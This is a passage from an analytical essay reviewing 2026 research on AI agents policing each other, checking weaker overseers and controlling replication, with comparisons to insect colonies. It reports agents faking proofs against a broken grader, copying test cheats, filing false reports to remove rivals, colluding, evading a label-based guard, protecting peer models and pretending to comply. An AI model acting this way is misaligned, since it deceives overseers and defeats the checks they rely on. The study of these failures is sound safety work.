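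The results in the lower half of the table depend on incentives, power or information, so they could apply to AI agents that never evolve. The example of unequal partners comes from an evolutionary model, but its formula only compares what the strong partner gains from continued help with what it gives up by helping in return. Selection would take many generations to favour the better option, but an agent could calculate it and choose it at once, or learn it in a few rounds. The formula applies only if the agent is pursuing the payoffs in it. An agent trained to keep promises may keep helping even when stopping would bring a higher payoff.

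The results in the upper half apply to AI agents only if something takes the place of selection, and some substitutes already exist. Bacteria need generations to evolve resistance to an antibiotic, but an agent can find a way past a monitor in a single run by trying one method after another. Preventing AI agents from evolving would therefore not prevent resistance to monitoring.

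## What happens when AI agents are left to police one another?

An AI agent that can report rivals for breaking rules can also report them falsely. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested how agents use this power in three simulated environments. In one, agents advertised products on social media and competed for the votes of simulated users. In another, pairs of chatbots answered the same request and users chose the better answer. In the third, fishing companies shared a lake whose fish stock could collapse from overfishing. Each environment had rules adapted from real policies, such as a ban on deceptive advertising, and each simulation ran for 15 rounds. Agents could report one another, and in the simplest version a single report permanently removed the accused agent.

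Half of the agents were misaligned. The researchers made some of these by training a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations, and others by telling the model to win by any means. The good agents were copies of the same model with harmless training or a friendly prompt.

The agents trained on bad advice and insecure code broke the rules more often than the good agents. In the advertising and chatbot environments, a much larger share of their reports was also false, and the system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. Nobody had trained or told these agents to misuse reporting, but some wrote in their reasoning that a report could eliminate a competitor.

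In the fishing environment, the same agents reported mostly real offenders. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that they did so out of self-interest too. An advertiser gains when any competitor is removed, honest or not, whereas a fishing company gains most when the one removed is emptying the lake. Bumblebee workers that eat their rivals' eggs similarly enforce a rule they break themselves. But self-interest did not always produce accurate reports. Fishing agents told to win at all costs made so many false accusations that most of the agents were gone within three rounds.

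### Giving each agent a reliability score

The obvious fix is to check each report before acting on it. Ye and Steinhardt used a model with less than a hundredth as many parameters as the agents, because a large model would be too expensive to run on every report. Checking helped, but an agent whose false report failed could file another in the next round. A stricter version removed any agent whose report failed the check. This stopped persistent liars, but it also removed honest agents that had made one mistake.

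The version that worked most consistently gives each agent a reliability score,

$$\rho = \frac{2+v}{3+v+k\,(1+2+\dots+f)}$$

where *v* is the number of its reports that the checker has upheld, *f* the number that the checker has rejected, and *k* how heavily false reports count. A new agent starts with a score of 2/3. When it reports another agent, the system adds the reporter's score to a running total of suspicion against the accused. Once that total reaches 2/3, the checker examines the accused agent's recent behaviour, and the system removes the agent if the checker finds a clear violation. The system then updates the scores of all the agents whose reports contributed, and sets the total back to zero.

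Suppose *k* is 3. One report from a new agent triggers a check. If the report is false, the agent's score falls to 1/3, and it takes two reports from agents with that score to trigger another check. After a second false report the score is 1/6, and it takes four. A false report reduces the weight of the agent's future reports but never removes the agent.

The growing penalty is meant to stop agents from mixing true reports with false ones. If true and false reports counted equally, an agent that filed the same number of each would settle at a score of about 0.5. If each false report counted three times as much as a true one, the agent would settle at 0.25. With the growing penalty, its score keeps falling, to 0.21 after three reports of each kind and 0.07 after ten.

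The table gives results for populations in which the misaligned agents were those trained on bad advice and insecure code. A value of 1 means the system did no better than removing agents at random, and a value of 2 means roughly that it removed rule-breakers twice as fast as other agents.

| What the system does with a report | Advertising | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the accused at once | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
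| Checks the report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Checks it, and removes the reporter if it is false | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Uses a score, with true and false reports counting equally | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Uses a score, with growing penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

The score with growing penalties came first or second in 11 of 12 combinations of environment and type of misaligned agent, and in eight it used less computing power than checking every report. The harsher rule did much better against agents explicitly instructed to abuse the reports (6.83 versus 1.83 in the chatbot environment), but with the trained agents it removed good chatbots faster than bad ones. The score is therefore the better choice for a designer who does not know what kind of misalignment to expect.

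Because the formula's penalties keep growing, even a mostly honest agent eventually loses its influence, though 15 rounds may be too few to reveal this. With *k* at 3, an agent whose reports are right nine times in ten would score 0.36 after 100 reports and 0.06 after 1,000. A system meant to run for months would need some way for old mistakes to expire.

### One hundred agents and a broken grader

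Unlike the agents in these simulations, those studied by Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind had no way to get a cheat removed. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that the team, which had set out to study collaboration, gave 71 mathematical problems to 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, and warned them that cheating would earn no credit. The agents could write on a public board and send private messages. Whenever an automated grader accepted a proof, the system copied it into a library that every agent could read.

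In the first 57 minutes the agents solved 37 problems honestly. Then one of them found a flaw that made the grader accept worthless proofs. Other agents learned the method from the library, and within 27 minutes they had faked solutions to the remaining 34 problems.

The researchers classed 9% of the agents as exploiters, which ignored the ban, and 5% as converts, which hesitated and then cheated. Another 24% objected, and 62% never noticed. The objectors, which outnumbered the cheats, posted public warnings, filed complaints and suggested fixes for the grader, and some stopped work in protest. None of this had any effect, because nobody was reading the complaints during the run and the agents had no way to challenge a proof, remove it from the library or penalise the agent that had submitted it.

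The rules of the contest also rewarded cheating. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, each problem closed permanently once an agent had submitted an accepted proof, so honest agents kept losing problems they were still working on. One agent that took up cheating saw that earlier cheats had suffered no consequences and concluded that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". The behaviour appeared again in other runs, so it was not a fluke. But because a case study has no comparison group, we cannot tell whether the library, the race or the unenforced warning contributed most to the cheating.

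A more serious case had already occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test coordinated through an unsanctioned message board and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, Anderson reported in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that at least one agent had cited its peers' behaviour as a reason to continue, and that there was no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the others.

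### How does cheating spread?

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) separated some of these influences in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the test and told agents to report any task they could not complete. Most experiments used one OpenAI model, and 7% of its agents cheated when working alone.

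Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. Of those that saw a cheat the system had accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Agents were influenced by whether the cheat had been accepted, as well as by seeing how it was done. In one experiment, 96% copied a cheat labelled as accepted, and 68% still copied it when told in an added line that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheat's author.

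A good reviewer did not stop the cheating either. Vaid had an AI reviewer judge each submission, and it approved only one of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that read them went on to cheat. Some of these might have cheated anyway, since a third of agents in another experiment cheated before seeing any teammate's work. When a worker bee eats an egg, nothing remains for other workers to learn from, but a rejected cheat left in the record can still show other agents how to cheat. Nobody has yet tested whether deleting rejected cheats would stop the spread.

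Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record showed no verdict on the cheat, but 82% did if the record showed it had been accepted. DeepMind's grader had accepted the false proofs before anyone could warn against them, which may help explain why the objectors had so little influence.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work, and planted one cheat in each network. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Three rounds after the cheating could first have spread, 30% of agents were cheating in networks where the planted honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% where they posted warnings. But when the same networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread must depend heavily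 on the task.

The habit of cheating also seems to pass poorly from one agent to its successor. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

### Can a weak agent corrupt a strong one?

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models until they cheated regularly, then showed the cheating code to other models as examples of a teammate's work. After ten examples from one of these small models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, although both are far more capable than the model they were copying. GPT-5.5 and several small models cheated in fewer than 1%, the small models perhaps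 because they could not work out how to cheat.

The researchers also calculated when cheating should spread along a chain of agents, each of which learns from the one before. Suppose an agent reads *k* accepted submissions, and a small fraction *x* of all accepted submissions are cheats. The chance that it sees a cheat is then about *kx*. Let *θ* be the chance that it copies a single cheat that it sees, and *u* the chance that it solves the problem honestly when it sees none. Cheats will make up about *kθx*/*u* of the submissions that the next agent reads, so they become more common if

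$$R = \frac{k\theta}{u} > 1$$

If an agent reads five submissions and copies a cheat 10% of the time, cheating spreads when the agent can solve 40% of the problems honestly (*R* = 1.25). It dies out when the agent can solve 80% (*R* ≈ 0.63), because honest solutions crowd out the cheats.

The experimental results were broadly consistent with this. On the full set of tasks, cheats generally became rarer along the chain. On hard tasks they persisted with several models, and in one series of chains they became more common as the code comments defending them became more persuasive. In Vaid's experiments an honest agent could never pass all the tests, and DeepMind's agents began to cheat once the easier problems were gone. The very high rates of copying in those experiments probably arose because the agents had run out of honest ways to succeed, and would probably be lower in ordinary work.

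Cheating can also win an agent more work. Hu and colleagues asked various models to act as managers and assign each task to one of four coders based on their past results. Several managers chose the cheating coder more often than they chose an honest version of the same coder. A manager that sees only test results can therefore select for cheating without approving of it.

### Who objects, and who listens?

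Models differ greatly in how readily they report a peer. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) put 1,260 agents into 420 teams and gave them programming tasks with the same kind of faulty test. Each team had three agents running the same model and a fourth member whose messages the researchers had written. The fourth member said it had cheated, said it had reported the faulty test, or stayed silent.

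When the cheating agent confessed, the two Claude models mentioned this in 87–97% of their final reports, while the other five models did so in 20% or fewer. Half of the teams knew that a human auditor would review their chat, but this made little difference. With an auditor, 31% of agents reported the cheat, compared with 29% without one. Agents also put little pressure on the cheat. In the 140 teams where it confessed, agents posted only 11 messages in total, and two of these urged it to own up.

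The fourth member's example had a small effect on average. When that member was silent, 63% of agents cheated, compared with 66% after it confessed to cheating and 56% after it set an honest example. The Claude models never cheated and two others nearly always did, whatever the example. DeepSeek V4 Pro changed much more, with a cheating rate of 45% after the honest example, 78% after silence and 98% after the confession.

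An objection also has no effect unless somebody acts on it. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with teams of agents running the same model on 12 business tasks, such as increasing a bank's profits or designing a cheaper policy for treating hospital patients. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams met the business goals better but followed the developer's ethical guidelines less closely. Human raters scored a sample of the consulting proposals for ethics on a scale from 0 to 1, giving single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38. Single agents refused more tasks, but about 78% of the ethics gap remained after the researchers excluded refusals.

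Their transcripts suggest why. Managers divided the work into narrow tasks, and agents that saw only one part seldom considered the ethics of the whole. In the consulting teams, some agents raised concerns by email, but the others ignored them and then left them off later emails. In the software teams, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve whatever passed. Agents that police others can therefore fail to restrain them, even when they are honest.

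The ethics gap varies by model and task. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared in the consulting and hospital tasks but remained just as large when agents designed a system for recommending news articles. Two GPT models showed no overall gap, though one scored poorly even when it worked alone.

Policing could weaken further if models protect one another. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports in its abstract that all the models tested took misaligned actions to protect another model.

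### Will AI agents pay to punish?

An agent usually loses very little by reporting a cheat. Researchers have also studied punishment that leaves the punisher worse off, in games where players contribute to a shared fund and can then spend their own money to fine those who gave too little. Among people, such fines help keep contributions high. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that fines did not increase cooperation among AI agents, whatever the size of the model.

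AI agents also seem disinclined to create this kind of punishment. In 30 trials in *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of agents debated which rules to adopt. They often proposed penalties, but always for an overseer or the system itself to apply, never for members to impose on one another at a loss to themselves.

Agents that reason better may cooperate less. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, in which ordinary language models contributed 69–94% of what they could to a shared fund. Models trained to reason at length contributed 27–63%, and some explicitly reasoned that they would do better by letting others contribute. An agent that maximises its own score in such a game will police others only if it is rewarded for doing so or loses almost nothing by it.

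### Putting enforcement outside the agents

Designers can avoid this problem by assigning the policing to something outside the group. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) simulated markets in which two AI firms repeatedly decided how much of each product to make. The firms could raise their profits by quietly dividing the market between them instead of competing. With no rule against this, severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs. A ban in the firms' instructions did not reliably reduce it. But when a separate program watched the public market results and imposed penalties from a published schedule, severe collusion fell to 5.6%. Each figure comes from 90 runs, and half of the pairings combined different models.

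A written rule did much better in another study. Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, gave an agent a confidential file and a choice of specialists to send it to. A colleague in the same organisation could handle the file, but an outside specialist often offered a higher payoff, and sending the file there required approval. The study ran 384 trials under each of six arrangements, five of which appear here:

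| Arrangement | Trials that ended in a violation |
|---|---|
| No rule | 46 |
| Brief written rule | 27 |
| Detailed written rule | 0 |
| Automatic guard that checks the file's current label | 22 |
| Automatic guard that checks the original restriction | 0 |

The detailed rule may have worked here because asking for approval only reduced an agent's payoff from 10 to 9, whereas the firms in the simulated market had to give up the extra profits of collusion. If so, written rules are least reliable when agents have the most to gain by breaking them.

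The weaker guard failed because it relied on a label that the agent could change, much as savannah bees rely on egg chemicals that the Cape honeybee clone seems to imitate. An agent could change the label from restricted to permitted by converting the file into another form, and all 22 violations under this guard followed such a change. The stronger guard succeeded because it checked a record that the agent could not alter. It blocked forbidden attempts in 51 trials, and in 44 of these the agent went on to finish the task properly. In nearly all these trials only one agent made decisions, so the study tests the guards but not how a group of agents might work together to get round them.

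External verifiers also make mistakes. When Hu and colleagues added a separate verifier to their coding teams, every verifier they tested reduced the number of cheats that got through. But even those that caught almost every cheat rejected some honest solutions.

### How do AI police compare with insect police?

Most of DeepMind's agents noticed nothing, but 24 found the fraud within half an hour and several worked out exactly how it was done, so detection was not the main failure. A honeybee colony does not need every worker to recognise a bad egg either, because any worker that recognises one can eat it. Bees also have an easier task, since they can judge an egg by its chemicals, while an AI agent may have to understand a proof or a program to tell that something is wrong.

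The larger difference is in the sanction. A bee acts alone and immediately, and she destroys the offender's gain, which is the egg. If she destroys one of the queen's eggs by mistake, the harm is limited because the queen can lay another. DeepMind's objectors could not take away the cheats' gains. Ye and Steinhardt's agents could, but only by having a competitor permanently removed, which makes a false accusation both tempting and damaging. A closer copy of the bees' method would cancel the fraudulent proof, reopen the problem and leave the agent in place. One of DeepMind's objectors asked the organisers to do much the same. According to Clark, the researchers recommend sanctions that increase gradually, along with a way to settle disputes.

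The AI results are weakest on deterrence. Worker bees acquiesce partly because a failed attempt wastes working time. In Vaid's experiments, an agent that refrained from cheating was certain to fail the test, so it had little to lose by trying. Most agents copied a cheat even after reading that its author had been caught. It is also unclear whether the reliability score deters lying, because the published results show which agents the system removed but not whether liars learned to stop.

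Even an agent that appears deterred may only be waiting for a chance to break the rules unobserved. Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026), in *Norms at a Price*, argue that training can reward or penalise only the behaviour that somebody scores. An agent that always obeys and one that obeys only when it might be observed will therefore receive the same training signal, as long as the second never breaks a rule during a scored test. They conclude that designers should make violations impossible where they can, instead of relying on agents to choose to obey. The argument does not show that trained agents are actually waiting for such a chance.

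Most of these experiments also matched agents of equal ability. DeepMind's 100 agents all ran one model, and the good and bad agents in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations shared a model but differed in training or instructions. An honest agent was therefore about as able to understand a cheat as the agent that devised it. Results were mixed in the few unequal cases. A very small checker improved outcomes in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, but it only had to recognise offences such as deceptive advertising. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, verifiers that knew a program had passed its tests were generally more likely to let a cheat through when it came from one of the stronger, commercial models.

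## Can weaker agents hold a much stronger one in check?

Weaker agents may not understand what a much more capable cheat has done, let alone be able to match it. In nature, weaker parties often have some other advantage. Ordinary genes outnumber a selfish one, honeybee workers control the larvae's food, and a worker that recognises a rival's egg can eat it, however strong the rival is. Weaker AI agents might likewise have numbers, a resource that the stronger agent needs, or information about what it has done.

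### Strength in numbers

Weaker agents can use their numbers against a stronger one by refusing to deal with it if it breaks the rules. For this to work, the strong agent must need partners, enough of the others must join the boycott, and they must be able to tell whom to refuse. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) models such a boycott in an imaginary farming economy that AI agents run without human control.

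Half the agents grow hops and half grow barley, and an agent can make beer only by trading with one that grows the other crop. It then gives some of its beer to humans and invests the rest in expansion. Agents that invest more win more new farms, which inherit their "constitution", a short list of written principles. Selection therefore favours agents that give less to humans. The agents' only defence is to read a partner's constitution before deciding whether to trade.

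A boycott of selfish agents does not protect generosity for long. When there are no selfish agents around, an agent that gives beer to humans but trades with anyone does just as well as one that enforces the boycott. Enforcement can therefore fade, and selfish agents can then spread. Chassang's remedy is for agents to refuse to trade with any partner whose constitution lacks the same restrictions, including this restriction on trading partners. When nearly everyone follows this rule, a rare deviant finds almost nobody to trade with and dies out.

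This works only while the enforcers have a large majority. Let *u* be the proportion of selfish agents and *s* the share of beer that enforcers give to humans. Selfish agents can trade only with one another, so they expand in proportion to *u*. Enforcers also trade only among themselves, and keep 1 − *s* of their beer. They grow faster than the selfish agents if

$$(1-s)(1-u) > u, \quad\text{or}\quad u < \frac{1-s}{2-s}$$

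If enforcers give away half their beer, they must make up more than two-thirds of the population. Random mutations will occasionally push them below that share, and recovery is much harder than collapse. Chassang calculates that, when mutations are rare, enforcers who give away a share *s* of their beer dominate a population of *N* agents for a fraction (1 − *s*)^(*N*−1) / (1 + (1 − *s*)^(*N*−1)) of the time. With ten agents and *s* at one half, that is about 0.2%.

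Chassang therefore proposes "pragmatic" enforcers, which give and boycott only when they are in a large majority. Otherwise they behave selfishly and humans get nothing from them, but they survive to give again when they regain a large majority. Under suitable conditions, they dominate the population at least half the time.

Chassang also ran the economy with 100 farms for 100 rounds, with an OpenAI model making the decisions. The table gives averages over ten runs:

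| Starting constitution | Share of beer given to humans | Total beer given to humans | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give half to humans | 13.9% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Also refuse partners that don't give | 21.6% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Also refuse partners without the same restrictions | 26.7% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Relax these rules when giving is rare | 33.0% | 4,334 | 77% |

Pragmatic enforcement did best, but giving declined over time under every constitution. The stricter boycott without the pragmatic rule prevented so much trade that humans got hardly any more beer than under the simpler boycott. Chassang replaced 40% of the farms each round to speed up evolution, so we can't tell from these runs how quickly giving would decline in a real system.

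All the farms in this economy depend equally on trade, but a capability gap could change that. An agent able to grow both crops would not need partners. If the others give away half their beer, such an agent could keep all of its own and outgrow them even under a total boycott, as long as it could brew more than half the normal amount alone. Chassang accepts that agents cannot discipline one another this way if production becomes heavily concentrated.

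### Holding something the strong agent needs

A weak party does not need a majority to restrain a strong one if it controls a resource the strong one needs. This works only if the strong party cannot get the resource elsewhere and the weak party is willing to withhold it. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask when human help could make it worthwhile for AI systems to benefit people.

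They model competing AI lineages whose members share weights and infrastructure, so that one failure can hit a whole lineage at once. Each instance of a model either spends a fraction *c* of its resources on serving people or spends everything on making more copies. People help an instance that served them with probability *s* and one that did not with probability 1 − *s*. The difference, *r* = 2*s* − 1, measures how accurately they direct their help. If this help includes a regular reward worth a fraction *B* of an instance's normal output, selection favours serving people all the time when

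$$rB \ge c$$

This has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with accuracy in place of relatedness. If service takes 10% of an instance's resources and people direct their help correctly 90% of the time, the reward must be worth at least 12.5% of normal output. At 60% accuracy, it must be worth at least 50%. Help that reaches every lineage equally doesn't favor those that serve people, because lineages that do nothing for people receive it too.

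Even without regular rewards, a lineage may serve people some of the time if they help it recover from failures. Let *p* be the chance of a failure in each AI generation, and *h* the lineage's ability to recover alone, as a fraction of what human help provides. When people direct their help perfectly, selection favours serving them in a proportion of cases equal to

$$f = \frac{p}{c} - (1-p)\,h$$

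or none if this is negative. With a 2% chance of failure and *c* at 10%, a fully dependent lineage serves people 20% of the time. Service disappears once the lineage can recover about a fifth as well alone as with human help. It also disappears, even in a fully dependent lineage, if people direct their help correctly less than about 86% of the time.

A lineage could become less dependent in two ways. It could put resources into its own recovery, and in the model it stops serving people altogether once this protects it more than serving them does. Or the AI population could grow until human help is spread too thinly to matter. Lo and Zhao add that people may stop checking which systems deserve help, since those who don't check enjoy many of the same benefits. That problem seems easier to solve, because a government could pay an agency to check, whereas their model treats checking as an inherited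 human trait.

In the model, a lineage that cannot recover without people cannot drive them to extinction, because it would collapse as they declined. But selection may still favour too little service for the human population to grow.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by treating the relationship as a bargain over resources. Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, so people need only a fifth of them to live as well as before. An AI that does not care about people gains by leaving them that fifth only if it would produce less than 80% as much without them. If it needs nothing from people, they must be able to destroy more than a fifth of its output to make sharing worthwhile for it. The same attack matters less as the AI grows, because damage equal to 30% of its output today would be only 3%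 once it produced ten times as much.

Bargaining also guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed. If an AI can harm people, they may accept a peaceful agreement that leaves them worse off than if AI had never existed. Mohseni therefore argues that mutual need cannot replace AI that cares about people. Mohseni also argues that when AI systems that keep more for themselves spread faster, such care lasts only while something reliably penalises systems that lack it.

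Mohseni assumes, without proving it, that AI becomes less dependent on people as it becomes more capable, but new tasks for people might keep appearing. Mohseni also cites Barnett's (2024) argument that an AI that doesn't need people has less reason to harm them. This is some comfort about deliberate attacks, but an AI could still take people's land and energy for other uses.

### When unequal agents bargain or share

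Experiments so far show that stronger agents usually gain an advantage, but not always a decisive one. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold the real belongings of 69 employees. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 as an agent. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, compared with a median price of $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

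The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals as fair as everyone else did, and of the 28 people who had one model in each of these two versions and switched between them, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. People cannot object to a disadvantage they do not notice, although the stakes here were small and the participants were all colleagues.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between models acting as buyers and sellers. GPT-5.2 took about 65% of the gains when selling to the weaker GPT-5-mini and 52% when buying from it. But patience mattered more than ability. In these pairings and in pairings of equal models, the buyer's share was about 67% when delay hurt the seller more and 26% when it hurt the buyer more. A weaker agent may therefore do better than a stronger one if delay hurts the stronger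 one more.

Ability also did not predict the winner when the models came from different companies. Alibaba's top model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to the top models from OpenAI and Google. This may help explain why *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which compared four models, found that better models were not better negotiators.

Weak models can also harm themselves. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the weakest group accepted loss-making deals in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest almost never did. Nearly all of these mistakes came from two older models that do not reason at length before answering. A simple program that checks whether each deal is profitable would catch them, so a good tool can partly make up for an agent's weakness.

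Power can come from the rules as well as from ability. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, had four copies of a model share a fund that doubled after each round, up to a limit, and collapsed if they took too much. In some games, one agent chose last, after seeing what the others had taken. The table shows how much less often the fund survived all 12 rounds than it did among equals, averaged over six models:

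| Power of the last agent | Fall in survival rate |
|---|---|
| Can take no more than the others | 53% |
| Can take everything that is left | 77% |
| Can also lie about the size of the fund | 87% |

These averages combine very different results across models. With GPT-4o, the fund always survived an agent that could take everything, but with GPT-5 it never did. Each figure comes from only five runs per model. The weaker agents could not punish the strong one or see one another's choices before making their own, so Borah's results show what happens without enforcement rather than how well enforcement works.

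### Can weaker agents see what it has done?

Chassang's boycott works only if agents can tell which others are selfish. If a selfish agent could display a false constitution, it would trade with everyone and keep all its beer, so it would expand twice as fast as agents that gave half away. Chassang points out that developers can choose to make an AI agent's principles visible, which evolution cannot do for an animal's. But publishing the principles does not prove that the agent follows them, and checking its decisions might expose a company's secrets. Agents could instead judge one another by past behaviour, as long as they can interpret it correctly.

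Holding a stronger agent in check gets harder as the capability gap grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested how much harder, using four games where one model tried to get away with something and another tried to stop it. In Mafia, five villagers had to identify a hidden killer. In Debate, a judge had to decide which of two debaters was right. In Backdoor Code, a reviewer looked for a flaw that another model had hidden in a program. In Wargames, a monitor tried to stop a fictional AI from escaping.

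The researchers gave each model one rating as an overseer (*E*_G) and another as the agent it had to catch (*E*_H). They used the Elo system from chess, in which the overseer's chance of winning is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

They then measured how these ratings changed with a model's general ability, which they took from a public Elo ranking of chatbots. On this scale, a model with a 400-point lead wins about ten times out of eleven. The table gives their estimates of how often oversight would succeed across such a gap:

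| Game | Estimated success | Role that gains more from general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | Overseer |
| Mafia | 13.5% | Overseer |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Agent under oversight |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Overseer |

A judge that guessed would be right half the time, so the figure for Debate is less encouraging than it looks. The estimates already account for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Each step is easier this way, but every step has to succeed, and three steps that each work 90% of the time will all work only about 73% of the time.

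In Debate and Wargames, agents with greater general ability were hardly any better at evading oversight, while more capable overseers were clearly better at overseeing. Weak overseers there seem to have failed mainly because of their own limits, so improving them could help even if the gap in ability between them and the agents they oversee stayed the same. Backdoor Code is more worrying because attackers gained more from ability than reviewers did. However, the flaws that stronger attackers inserted were more likely to work but no harder to spot.

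These models date from early 2025 or earlier, and they deceived their overseers because the researchers told them to, so we should not treat the percentages as forecasts for current systems.

Harsher penalties do not make up for poor information. Lo and Zhao consider an AI for which complying uses 10% of its resources and pretending to comply uses 15%, while inspectors misjudge one in ten of the systems that do not pretend. The punishment is a cut in the number of copies a system can make. Honest compliance is the best strategy only if this cut is between about 12% and 56%. If the cut is smaller, open defiance is the better strategy, and if it is larger, pretending is better than complying and risking wrongful punishment. A more capable AI might find it easier to pretend. If pretending used only 11% of its resources, no penalty would make honest compliance the best strategy.

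Information is also useless to an agent that cannot act on it. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports that AI negotiators often worked out early and accurately what the other side wanted, but did not use this knowledge to trade concessions.

### Would the weaker agents take its side?

All this assumes that the weaker agents oppose the strong one. Engels and colleagues warn that capable debaters might work together to deceive the judge instead of exposing each other's errors. Agents cooperated in a similar way in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, where, according to Chassang, one agent organised hundreds of others. That agent had also accepted an earlier agent's mistaken idea of how the test was scored, so the group spread errors as well as methods.

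Chassang's strict boycott is a partial answer, because it excludes both the rule-breaker and any agent that deals with it. An agent that sides with a strong rule-breaker loses its other partners, but this deters it only if the strong agent cannot replace what those partners provided.

The weaker agents might also have reason to distrust the strong one. Mohseni notes that a party whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms, so the weaker side may do better to act early. The same could be true among AI agents, since the strong agent may later stop needing allies that are useful to it now.

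Even loyal agents may all miss the same thing. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 10% chance of noticing a particular kind of fraud. If their chances are independent, at least one will almost certainly notice. If they are copies with identical blind spots, the chance is only 10%. Ten independent groups of ten copies would have a 65% chance. The parliament of genes works because different genes can produce different suppressors, and copies of a single agent lack that variety.

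Mafia is the closest of these experiments to a coalition against a stronger opponent. Five villagers faced one killer, but because they had to agree on whom to vote out, a persuasive killer could turn them against one another. Honeybees avoid this problem because each bee can remove an egg without the others' agreement. Letting each agent act alone would avoid it too, but would also let mistaken or dishonest accusers act without anyone's agreement.

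Chassang also suggests that the agents around a rule-breaker could act as informants, as local civilians do for governments fighting insurgents. Developers would train agents to reject misconduct themselves, recognise it in others, keep the evidence and explain it clearly to people or other agents. They would also reserve some highly capable models for monitoring, so that other agents could not learn to evade them. An informant can be much weaker than the agent it reports because it only needs to notice a problem and report it, but whoever receives the report must be strong enough to act on it.

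## Can limits on copying do for AI what a protected germline does for animals?

It might be possible to stop a very capable agent from leaving successors even if nobody can follow everything it does. Animals set their germline apart early, so a mutant skin cell cannot get into an egg or sperm however much it multiplies. The equivalent for AI would be to let only authorised systems create new agents, and to control what those agents inherit.

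Müller, Steels and Szathmáry recommend something like this in their paper on AI evolution. In the abstract reprinted by The Living Library, they propose to "gate replication", treat variants of a model as genetic material, and change selection pressures to disfavour deception. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want central human control over AI reproduction to be absolute, because any weaker control would favour the variants that evade it.

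Rana and Singh suggest rules a regulator could check. Developers of high-impact agent systems would keep ancestry records covering prompts, memory, tools, reward models and merged weights. Each variant would carry a revocable digital signature. No agent could acquire cloud computing on its own or deploy itself without supervision, and developers would have to run shutdown tests they had specified in advance.

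Rules like these would probably let a few unauthorised copies through. Whether a few matter depends on how fast the authorised population is growing.

### A growing population of dying lineages

Cadotte models a system that controls copying well but not perfectly. Authorised agents create more authorised agents, so their number, *H*, grows by a factor *a* each generation. Each one also produces an average of *c* unauthorised agents, such as copies that start running outside the permitted environment. Monitoring removes these so quickly that each leaves an average of only *b* successors, where *b* is less than 1. If *U* is the number of unauthorised agents, then

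$$H_{t+1} = aH_t, \qquad U_{t+1} = bU_t + cH_t$$

Suppose there are no unauthorised agents at the start. The authorised agents of generation *s* then add *cH*₀*aˢ* of them, and by generation *t* only a fraction *b*^(*t*−1−*s*) of that group remains. Adding up all the groups gives

$$U_t = cH_0\sum_{s=0}^{t-1} a^s\, b^{\,t-1-s} = cH_0\,\frac{a^t-b^t}{a-b}$$

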